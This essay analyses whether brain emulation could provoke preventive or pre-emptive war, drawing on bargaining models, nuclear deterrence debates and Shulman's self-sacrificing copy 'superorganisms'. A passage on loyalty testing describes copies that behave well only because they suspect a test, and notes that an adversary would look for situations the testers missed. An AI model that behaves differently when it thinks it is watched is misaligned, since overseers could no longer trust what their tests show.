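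Powell's mechanism is hard to test for a different reason. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) argues that the large, rapid economic shifts the mechanism requires are exceedingly rare. One economy has usually taken decades to overtake another, which leaves time to adjust. The historical record therefore contains few cases like the one emulation might produce, and the long peace through many slow shifts is weak evidence that a fast one would be peaceful.

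The same logic appears in other settings, which gives it some indirect support. Powell (2004) showed that earlier models of coups, secessionist civil wars and interstate wars share a common problem. Two sides have to divide a stream of benefits, they can't commit to future divisions, and what each could secure by force changes over time. The mechanism is therefore general, but this doesn't show how often it has caused real wars.

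### A two-period example

A simple model shows how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose a declining side and a rising side divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, with the rising side making the offers. The declining side would win a war this year with probability *p1* and a war next year with a lower probability *p2*. The winner gets that year's prize and any later one. War reduces the declining side's payoff by *c*, whichever year it happens.

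Next year the rising side will offer only as much as the declining side could expect from fighting then, which is *p2* − *c*. It may promise more, but nothing will hold it to that. This year it can offer at most the whole prize, which is 1. The best peaceful outcome for the declining side is therefore

1 + *p2* − *c*

If it fights this year, it has a chance *p1* of winning both prizes, so it can expect

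2 × *p1* − *c*

The cost is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. No offer can prevent war when

2 × *p1* − *p2* > 1

Suppose a declining side's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3, with a war cost of 0.1. Fighting now is worth 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5. Peace is worth at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, even if the rising side hands over all of this year's prize, so the declining side attacks. If its chance instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, fighting is worth 1.1 and peace is still worth up to 1.2. The rising side can then keep the peace by offering at least 0.9 of this year's prize, which it would prefer to a war.

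The condition can also be written as *p1* − *p2* > 1 − *p1*, which means that the fall in the declining side's chance of winning must exceed the rising side's present chance. In this model, a side that now has no better than an even chance will not start a preventive war, however badly it expects to do later, so the danger comes from strong states that expect to weaken. In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), Hanson similarly argues that a big technological disruption gives hope to those who are behind and fear to those who are ahead.

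Peace is harder to maintain when the future is longer. With a third prize in a third year, and a chance of winning that stays at 0.3 after the first year, the declining side from the peaceful case can expect 3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting and at most 1 + 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.5 from peace, so it now attacks. If emulation changed the balance of power in a few months and the new balance lasted for decades, the stakes after the shift would be very large compared with anything the rising side could offer before it.

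Slow shifts in power are less likely to cause war than rapid ones. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* contrasts rapid shifts with a case Fearon had analysed, where capabilities change at a constant rate in an indefinite game and the sides can avoid war. When the balance of power shifts gradually, the declining side loses little by accepting another year of peace.

The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the declining side with no chance of winning next year. It would then have to accept getting nothing that year, so peace is worth at most 1 to it. It will fight now if 2 × *p1* − *c* is greater than 1. With a cost of 0.1, that means it will fight if its chance of winning now is above 55 per cent.

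The rising side can avoid this by giving away something it can't take back. In the first example, peace becomes possible if the declining side's chance of winning next year stays at 0.6 or more, since 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. A country close to running emulations could achieve this by giving its rival the code and some good brain scans. It would lose its lead, but the rival would keep the gift after the balance of power changed, whereas a promise of future payments could be broken. The diffusion that Hanson expects for commercial reasons would also reduce the motive for preventive war if it came early enough.

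In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argues that people can frame any new technology as a fight to the finish, and that the framing becomes true once a substantial group believes it. Governments have wasted a lot of money on races they were told they had to win, and they tend to overestimate the advantage of being first. He asks anyone who expects emulation to lead to total war to explain why it differs from other big technologies, which mostly spread through trade.

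Powell's mechanism suggests that one possible answer is the speed of the shift in power. In the two-period example, war can break out even if neither side hates the other or expects an attack. But this answer is only as reliable as the forecast of a large and rapid shift, and Hanson is right that leaders who constantly hear about such a shift may act on it whether or not it is coming.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that the mechanism doesn't meet the historian Geoffrey Blainey's requirement that an account of why wars start must also explain why they end. If a coming shift in power is the reason to fight, fighting has to stop the shift. Bombing a rival's data centres would destroy machines, but surviving copies of the code could run on new ones. The attack would then only delay the rival, although a few months might be enough for the attacker to get emulations of its own.

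### When rivals can't see each other's progress

The two-period example treats the coming shift as known and unavoidable. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), consider a state that can choose whether to build up its strength. If its rival can see the programme, the threat of a preventive attack may deter the state from building. In the 0.8-to-0.3 case, a rising side that is attacked can expect less than 0.4 over the two years. If it leaves the balance at 0.8, it can get 0.5 by bargaining, so it does better not to build, and there is no war.

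Secrecy removes this protection. Suppose the declining side thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is secretly building emulations, in which case its own chance of winning will fall to 0.3. Otherwise it will stay at 0.8. Assume that an innocent rival and a guilty one would make the same offer, and that the truth will come out next year. Even if the rival offers the whole of this year's prize, peace is worth

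1 + *q* × 0.2 + (1 − *q*) × 0.7 = 1.7 − 0.5 × *q*

Fighting is still worth 1.5, so the declining side attacks if *q* is above 40 per cent. A country with no secret programme could be attacked because it could not prove that it had none. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The main public justification for the invasion was that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but inspectors found none afterwards.

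Satellites can't show what software a data centre runs, but Delaney notes that a spy inside the project could learn a good deal. More information may not calm a rival, because it may show that the feared programme exists and is nearly finished. In one model of a strong state watching a weaker one arm, the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its existence alone.

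Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a different danger, that a state in a hurry will cause an accident that harms everyone. In their model, two states race for a powerful technology. Each starts with some research capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety, which slows its progress. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. With decisiveness at 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time. At 6 it wins about 65 per cent of the time, and at 50 almost always.

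In the model, a race is more decisive when the better team wins more reliably. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Showing each side the other's capability has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart take fewer risks, and states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. On balance, openness reduces the risk, except when the race is very decisive. Decisiveness does not depend on how much the winner gains, so even a 64-fold advantage for the first country with emulation would not by itself make the race decisive. Early research into emulation could be very unpredictable, which would make the race less decisive.

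Two historical cases illustrate the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961, when they had about 40, they discovered that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret. It assembled its first in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival started a race in response.

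These races did not lead to war, and the evidence on whether arms races in general do is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that early studies found a link between rapid arming and the outbreak of war, while later ones found it only for some kinds of race. In one later study, most arms races were associated with a higher risk of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals were not. Emery-Xu and colleagues also doubt that bargaining over shares of a pie is a good model of a contest whose winner might suddenly gain power on a huge scale. The two-period example can represent such a gain as a very low *p2*, but it doesn't represent what the winner would want.

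### The American nuclear monopoly

The best-known test of the preventive motive began on 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. The United States did not attack its hostile rival during those four years, even though it alone had a revolutionary weapon and had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to catch up eventually.

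Some people wanted the United States to strike the Soviet Union first, including the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought war with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union was inevitable. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* quotes his best-known remark: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950. According to the same paper, the opportunity had gone by 1953, when the Soviet arsenal was large enough to retaliate effectively.

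One explanation for the peace, under the model, is that the shift in power was too small. Early atomic bombs were few and had to be delivered by aircraft. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that the Soviet army might have overrun the rest of Europe. The United States was also still much richer than the Soviet Union after losing its monopoly in 1949. If its chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.5, then 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9, and peace was possible. The figures are invented, but they show that a country can lose a monopoly without losing enough power to rule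 out peace.

This explanation is weaker because it assumes that a war costs the same whenever it is fought. A war after 1949 threatened to cost the United States far more than one before it, and in the model a higher future cost makes fighting now more attractive. If war will cost the declining side 0.2 more next year than this year, the threshold drops from 1 to 0.8, and the same invented figures would result in war.

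Other factors probably restrained American leaders too. The country had just finished a world war and brought most of its soldiers home. Intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so an attack seemed less urgent. Many Americans thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong. The American government also tried to negotiate. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under an international body linked to the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, since it and its allies could expect to be outvoted there.

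The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is evidence against any claim that a temporary monopoly on a powerful technology automatically leads to war. It is weaker evidence about emulation, mainly because emulation could make economies grow much faster. Four years of ordinary growth didn't transform the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. If economies doubled every 18 months, a four-year lead would make the leader's economy six to seven times as large as its rival's. If they doubled every month, the leader would reach its physical limits long before four years had passed. Shulman and Armstrong argue that if progress accelerated enough, such a gap would let the leader make its monopoly permanent while losing far fewer lives and using far fewer resources than the United States would have in the 1940s.

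The United States was already the strongest state when it built the atomic bomb in 1945, and it faced a slow decline from a position of safety. Truman and his advisers had years to argue about preventive war, find reasons against it and get used to living with a nuclear rival. With emulation, the first country to succeed might instead be a middling power, and the strongest state might have only a few months to decide whether to stop it.

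## First-strike advantage

Being the first country to run emulations is different from having an advantage in attacking first. During its nuclear monopoly, the United States didn't need to strike quickly to avoid an atomic attack, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs. But two equally advanced countries would both have a strong reason to attack first if each could disable the other's forces by surprise.

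A first-strike advantage is the difference in a side's chance of winning between attacking first and being attacked first. Writers on emulation sometimes confuse it with an inventor's lead, for example when they attribute a race to build the first emulation to the advantage of striking first. A first-strike advantage can lead to pre-emptive war, because a side fears an imminent attack, whereas an inventor's lead is more likely to cause preventive war, because a side fears being weaker later.

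The prospect of a first-strike advantage can also give states a reason for preventive war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on very rapid technological change, points out that if a new technology will soon let one state destroy another's ability to retaliate, some states may have reason to attack before the technology is ready.

### When neither side can afford to wait

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. They would agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. People who trade repeatedly can punish a cheat in later trades, but a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person may be killed and unable to retaliate.

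In the earlier bargaining model, A's chance of winning was the same whoever attacked. Suppose instead that A wins with probability *pf* if it strikes first and *ps* if B does. A will keep the peace if its share of the prize, *x*, is at least *pf* − *cA*. B wins with probability 1 − *ps* when it strikes first, so B will keep the peace if *x* is no more than *ps* + *cB*. A division can satisfy both only if

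*pf* − *ps* ≤ *cA* + *cB*

The first-strike advantage must not exceed the combined cost of the war. If war costs each side 0.15, the limit is 0.30.

| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Smallest share that keeps A from attacking | Largest share for A that keeps B from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

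In the last row, each side would attack unless it got at least 55 per cent of the prize, so no division can satisfy both. Both would still prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same moment, which would be worth about 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each. But either could get 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 by attacking while its rival kept to the agreed split.

This commitment problem arises only if attacking improves a side's odds of winning. If attacking just takes fewer resources than defending, Fearon finds that the range of workable deals narrows but the problem doesn't arise. New weapons might also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival could then become more cautious. A cyberattack that would either wipe out the enemy or fail and provoke retaliation might have this effect.

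Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often eliminates the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by leaving less room for error. Suppose A believes that war would do B damage worth 0.15, when the true figure is 0.08, and offers an even split. With no first-strike advantage, B would accept any division that gave A up to 0.58, so the mistake would do no harm. If the side that strikes first has a 0.6 chance of winning, B will attack if A gets more than 0.48. An even split would then lead to war, although both sides would have preferred a division that gave A 0.46.

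War could also start when neither side wants to attack but each fears that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that such fears could reinforce each other until one side attacked. Fearon thinks two states could usually clear up the misunderstanding by talking, and he cites Powell's argument that rational adversaries would not get caught in such a spiral. Both replies assume that the two sides have time to talk.

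### How emulation could reward attacking first

Malicious software could erase a country's emulations without damaging its computers. Suppose two countries each have a million emulations, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the emulations running after the opening attack. If a surprise attack erases half of the victim's emulations, the attacker has 1 million against 500,000 and a two-in-three chance of winning. The first-strike advantage is 0.33, slightly more than two sides with costs of 0.15 each can tolerate. If the attacker also fills the emptied computers with its own copies, it has 1.5 million against 500,000, and the advantage rises to 0.5.

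Erasing minds could also make war more profitable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) observes that the main attraction of a nuclear first strike is that it removes the fear of suffering one. He expects that war would be more likely if a nuclear attack also brought great economic gains. An attacker who erased the minds in a data centre could put the machines to work the same day, whereas bombing a city destroys much of what a conqueror might want.

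The advantage would be larger if most emulations lived in a few places, as in the megacities that Scientific American describes. Fast emulations would have some reason to live close together, because long-distance conversation would be slow for them. A message takes roughly 0.07 seconds to travel from London to New York and back, which would feel like more than a minute to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. Colleagues who wanted to talk normally would need to be in the same region, so a country's emulations could end up concentrated in a handful of targets.

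Emulations that think faster than humans would make surprise attacks easier. At a thousand times human speed, emulated planners would have about a week to work during a ten-minute telephone call between two presidents. In that time they could find a flaw in the enemy's defences, write software to exploit it, and revise the plan when part of it failed. The advantage would be greatest in attacks on computers, because tanks and missiles would not move any faster. A country whose leaders had to confer before responding might lose most of its emulations before they agreed on what was happening.

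Leaders already face a version of this problem. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes how hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones shorten the time to respond to a nuclear attack, which makes a first strike more likely to succeed. A few scholars conclude that automated retaliation could help keep the peace, while critics consider it highly dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide whether to launch, but that machine speed is one way AI could make humans more likely to choose war.

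A president could leave the decision whether to strike to a fast emulated copy. The copy would have the president's judgement and could think for subjective weeks, but it would have to rely on sensor data from the first few seconds and couldn't wait for slower humans to check it. Copies on opposite sides could at least talk to each other at the same speed, if their governments had set up a connection beforehand.

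### Backups, dispersal and disconnected machines

Backups could remove most of the advantage of erasing an enemy's emulations. In the example with a million emulations on each side, suppose the victim quickly restores four-fifths of those it lost. The attacker then has 1 million emulations against the victim's 900,000, and its first-strike advantage falls from 0.33 to about 0.05. Peace is easy to maintain at that level, even between rivals who dislike each other.

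The backups would have to be somewhere the malicious software couldn't reach, and the victim would need working computers to run them on. An attacker might also infect the emulations months before activating the software, so that recent backups were infected too. Older backups would be safer, but the restored officers would remember nothing that happened after the backups were made, including the current defence plans. The restoration would also have to be quick, because if it took a week and the war lasted a day, the backups would save the victim's citizens without improving its chance of winning.

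Spreading hardware over thousands of sites would make a bombing campaign much harder to plan, although conversations between emulations at distant sites would be slow. Different sites could run different software, so that one flaw wouldn't expose them all. Keeping some computers off the network would force an attacker to find an insider or send someone to each building.

None of these measures punishes the attacker. A backup in a vault can't fight until someone runs it on a computer and arms it, so a country that wanted to deter an attack would also need a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. Nuclear weapons could provide this, because a virus that erased every emulation in the country would leave its human submarine crews alive and armed. If emulations had replaced those crews, the virus might erase them too.

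*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit of value by attempting a strike and another 100 if the strike fails and the target retaliates. A strike with a 50 per cent chance of success is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 102 units. This threshold falls to about 12 units at a 90 per cent chance of success and about 2 at 99 per cent.

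The formula assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose a government sees a one-in-ten chance that its rival will strike first and do the same damage, 100. Its expected loss from waiting is then 10, and the threshold for a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success drops from about 12 to about 1. The government might then attack over very little, so each side is safer if its rival also feels secure.

The same paper argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, lacks this safeguard because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. This argument concerns being first to invent AGI, and it holds only if the winner could also prevent nuclear retaliation.

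### The security dilemma

States often make their neighbours less safe by trying to make themselves safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this security dilemma in 1978. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) summarises Jervis's argument that when technology, geography or politics makes attacking easier and more effective, states compete harder for security and wars become more likely. Jervis also asked whether states could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can't, they have to prepare for an attack even when a neighbour is arming only out of fear.

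Nuclear weapons created this problem too. Bostrom points out that enough hardened missile silos could assure one side that it could retaliate, but that an arsenal of that size would also threaten the other side with a disarming first strike. Hardened computers running emulations would likewise protect a country from attack, but also from retaliation after an attack of its own.

Suppose A and B each have a 0.6 chance of winning a war if they strike first and a 0.4 chance if they strike second. Fighting would cost each side 0.15 of the prize, so an even split keeps the peace. A then hardens its data centres, which raises its chance of winning if B strikes first from 0.4 to 0.45 and cuts its cost of fighting from 0.15 to 0.05. The first-strike advantage has shrunk, but A will now attack if it gets less than 55 per cent of the prize, and B will attack if A gets more than 60 per cent. The range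 of peaceful deals has halved and no longer includes an even split. B is worse off even if A acted purely out of fear.

Copying soldiers would be even harder to interpret. An emulated army could multiply in an afternoon, so a rival could not safely wait to see the copies before responding and would have to count every idle computer as a possible soldier. Both countries might then keep far more machines ready than either wanted. Even a plan to back up the whole population could look like preparation for a war in which the government expected heavy losses.

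Governments could choose defences that would be of little use in an attack. For example, two rivals could store backups in a neutral country that released them only after a month's delay. The delay would make the backups useless for launching a surprise attack, but they would still guarantee that neither population could be permanently lost. Spare data centres near a border would allow a quicker recovery but would look much more threatening.

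### Whether technology could defeat nuclear retaliation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated whether advanced AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might locate every mobile missile launcher or make a missile shield possible, giving one state a "strategic monopoly" on power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons could disable command systems and warheads very quickly, and that AI could make submarines easier to find.

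Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They observe that nuclear bombs are a 1940s technology, need no computer to explode, and aren't on a network. Hackers might still be able to attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Goldstein and Salib worry more about how governments would respond if their arsenals seemed to be in danger. A government might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either would help preserve the ability to retaliate, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

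*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, makes the most detailed case that deterrence would survive. Winter-Levy is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani is a former White House technology official. They consider three ways to prevent retaliation: destroying all the enemy's weapons, shooting down whatever it launches, and cutting off its leaders from its forces.

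Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because the attacker has to find them in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that background noise drowns out their engines and they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Truck-mounted missiles are easier to find, and AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, but defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster driving.

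A missile shield would have less than half an hour to track and hit hundreds of objects, many of them decoys, moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An attacker trying instead to cut off the leadership would face bunkers 700 metres underground and more than 150 separate American command and warning systems. British submarines also carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

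Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattacks the most plausible route to a first-strike advantage, since even a short delay in the enemy's response could help the attacker. But the attacker couldn't test its software on the enemy's real network without appearing to start a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

An attacker would also need almost complete success. If the enemy had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, it would destroy all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. By Winter-Levy's figures, one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Some strategists nonetheless hold, in line with long-standing American policy, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so an imperfect strike could still have military value. In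 Winter-Levy's view, how much damage a country would accept is a political question that technology can't settle.

A June 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees, arguing that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The country leading in AI could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming strike, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) shows how slow the response could be. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century.

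Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance could open "windows of vulnerability", in which one country's technology improved faster than its rival could adapt. The rival would have some warning if the country covered the ocean with sensors, but might have none if it only got better at analysing existing satellite images. They also expect an arms race even if deterrence survives, with more warheads, more hurried launchers and more accidents. Governments would begin that race with fewer agreed limits than they had a few years ago. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

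### How far the argument applies to emulation

Emulated analysts would face the same physical obstacles to finding submarines, however long they studied sonar recordings. Cheap defences would also remain useful. A country without emulations could put nets over its roads and build wooden decoys of missile launchers until it had better options.

An attack on emulations would be easier to test than one on nuclear command networks. An attacker could buy the same commercial computers that its rival's data centres used, run its own emulations on them, and see whether the malicious software erased them. The rival's emulated population might therefore be much more exposed to a first strike than its nuclear forces. Erasing that population would still be dangerous if the rival had nuclear-armed submarines and regarded the attack as an act of war.

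Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect institutions to slow an attacker down, because armed forces would need to test new equipment and rewrite their doctrine after a breakthrough. Emulated staff could do much of that work quickly, which would weaken this protection. A human president would still have to decide whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an untested plan.

Backups could weaken deterrence. Governments fear retaliation largely because it kills their people, but a country could restore emulated citizens from copies stored far away. Suppose this cut the damage from retaliation in the earlier formula from 100 to 20. The minimum prize that would justify a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success would then fall from about 12 to about 3. Retaliation would still destroy power stations and factories and kill any humans nearby, so the damage would fall by less in a country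 where most voters were biological humans.

A state without nuclear weapons, or a group of emulations without a territory, would have to find another way to retaliate. It could keep malicious software in reserve, but this would be less reliable than nuclear missiles on submarines. The software would depend on flaws in the enemy's computers that a routine update might remove, and its owner couldn't demonstrate it without showing the enemy what to fix. Each side might therefore feel pressure to use its software while it still worked. A first-strike advantage would be much more dangerous between rivals that relied on such weapons than between nuclear powers.

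### How often fear of attack has started a war

Truly pre-emptive wars seem to be very rare. According to the Carnegie Council, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the past century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967. In the last, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Because the aircraft were parked in the open, striking first gave Israel a large advantage. Emulations housed in a few poorly protected data centres might give an attacker a similar advantage.

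Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted pre-emptive and preventive wars together. He examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and looked for cases in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is that 29 per cent, or about 23, were pre-emptive or preventive. His data can't separate the two because they don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble. Reiter's small count suggests that most were preventive, and Fearon also thinks that preventive motives have mattered more than pre-emptive ones.

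Nuclear history fits this pattern. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers came to have reasonably secure retaliatory forces, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The crises of those years ended without a nuclear war, but a few dangerous years are weak evidence that such a situation is safe. Bostrom asks how the Cold War might have gone if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect.

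Striking first has also had political drawbacks. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to look like the aggressor, even though German generals saw a large military advantage in moving quickly. An attacker that erased a rival's emulations with untraceable software might avoid both blame and retaliation.

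## Copies willing to be sacrificed

A threat to retaliate deters only an attacker who minds the damage. Shulman argues that "superorganisms", his term for groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves, might mind losing members much less than human governments do. He expects superorganisms to outcompete rivals in ordinary business before they fight any war.

### Why accepting deletion pays

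Running short-lived copies of an emulation saved at its sharpest would avoid the hours that human workers lose to tiredness, boredom and sleep. Employers could use the same method in stages for longer jobs. Suppose an emulated lawyer needs a week to learn a case and must then draft 100 documents, each taking an hour. Her employer could save her after she had learned the case and slept well, then run 100 copies for an hour, with each copy drafting one document.

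This raises output once, whereas training could raise it repeatedly. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them all, and using the best as the template for the next round. If each round produced a worker 5 per cent better than the last, 20 rounds would produce one about 2.7 times as good. After each round, the employer would have to delete the rejected copies to free their computers, which is much easier if the copies don't object. Some training methods would suit only one mind, so competitors couldn't borrow them.

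Hanson calls copies made for a day's work or less "spurs". In *The Age of Em* he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever the copy would have learned from the task.

### Why competition would favour it

Suppose competition has pushed wages down to the $10 an hour that a computer costs. A self-sacrificing lineage that gets 20 per cent more done in an hour can pay up to $12 for the same computer. Owners will rent to that lineage, and emulations that depend on wages will have no computers to run on. Shulman therefore thinks that in an unregulated market, even a modest advantage could lead to superorganisms making up most of the emulated population.

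Superorganisms would also be better at protecting their inventions. A firm that trained an outstanding worker would lose most of its profit if the worker copied itself freely, because the wage would soon fall to the cost of the hardware. Other firms would need patents and courts to prevent such copying, but members of a superorganism could choose not to copy themselves. Governments could ban superorganisms, though they might need emulated police to enforce the ban and might fall behind countries without one.

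All this requires people whose copies would accept deletion. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would have mostly the same desires as humans, even those that no longer served a purpose. The desire to avoid death is presumably one of them. But he also expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people, so only a few people whose copies would accept deletion would be needed.

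Shulman suggests looking for copies willing to be sacrificed among followers of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who hold that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, which another copy can provide. A soldier willing to die for her country once might do it a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life projects. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have some reason to encourage self-sacrifice. If it makes two copies and cares equally about both, it does best when each cares about the other as much as about itself, so it would want to train them to do so.

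### Loyal soldiers and officials

Copies made from one saved state start with the same motives, so testing some of them shows how the rest are likely to behave. If 3,000 copies are offered a staged bribe and none takes it, the chance that the next copy would take it is very probably below one in a thousand. An army can't test human recruits this way, because each is a different person. But the result holds only for situations like the test, and an enemy would look for a situation the testers hadn't thought of.

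Experience could still change a copy's loyalties. Shulman's solution is to replace each copy, after a short period of work, with a new one made from the same saved brain state. A government could then staff its army, police and civil service with billions of officials whose views never drifted.

Hanson describes another source of loyalty in *The Age of Em*. Emulations would agree to be placed occasionally in simulations they couldn't tell from reality. Anyone in an unusual situation would suspect a test and behave well. An officer invited to join a coup might therefore report it. But an officer ordered to launch a real attack might obey, believing it was an exercise.

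Competition could undermine this reliability. Shulman warns that it might force superorganisms to adopt alterations that raise output but carry some risk of insanity or changed values. Each alteration would make the earlier loyalty tests less informative.

### When retaliation kills nine in ten

Shulman imagines two powers armed with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own lives, even a successful attack would be a disaster, because each of them would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would lose the same share of its members, but could replace them as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. Shulman thinks it would regard this as no worse than its daily deletion and replacement of members.

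In the bargaining model, such a superorganism has a low cost of war. Take the earlier dispute over $100, in which each side has an even chance of winning and neither gains by striking first:

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Settlements both prefer to war (A's share) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $30 to $70 |
| $2 | $20 | $48 to $70 |
| $2 | $2 | $48 to $52 |

Tolerance for casualties lowers the cost of war, which narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting but doesn't eliminate it. The side that tolerates casualties can demand a better deal, but a smaller misjudgment can now lead to war. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over $100, which the winner of a war would take. Each has a 50% chance of winning, but A believes its chance is 55%. If war would cost each side $20, A would accept as little as $35 and B would concede up to $70, so they could still reach a deal.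 If war would cost each side only $2, A would demand at least $53 and B would fight rather than concede more than $52.

A government also gains by seeming indifferent to casualties, whether or not it is. Its rivals would have trouble telling a real superorganism from an ordinary population whose leaders were bluffing, which adds to the problem of hidden resolve.

The 90 per cent example is more dangerous because losses from fighting are low and whichever side attacks first is certain to win. Under these conditions, no division of the prize can keep the peace unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting are worth at least as much as the whole prize. Losses would usually be that high for people who fear death. But if two superorganisms each valued their own losses at a tenth of the prize, each would attack unless it got at least nine-tenths, which both cannot get.

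If backups and protected forces cut the first-strike advantage to 0.05, the same two superorganisms could remain at peace, because their combined losses from war, 0.2, would exceed that advantage. Indifference to death would therefore matter most where a surprise attack already gave a large advantage.

### What a superorganism would still lose

Members of a superorganism may not fear deletion, but they need computers, power stations and factories to pursue their shared aims. If retaliation destroyed 90 per cent of these, the economy would have to double about 3.3 times to recover. That would take a little over three months if output doubled monthly, five years if it doubled every 18 months, and nearly 80 years at 3 per cent annual growth.

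A third power that had stayed out of the war could take advantage of this weakness. If it had started at the same size as the attacker, it would now be ten times as large, and would remain so as long as both grew at the same rate. An attack that completely destroyed the rival might also leave little worth taking. Shulman's example is most convincing for weapons that erase minds but spare machines, since both sides' computers would then be ready for new copies.

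Shulman's soldier accepts death only if other copies live on. A superorganism whose last backup copies were stored in a few vaults might therefore fear an attack on those vaults much as a human fears death. A rival would deter it more effectively by threatening its factories and backups than by threatening its population.

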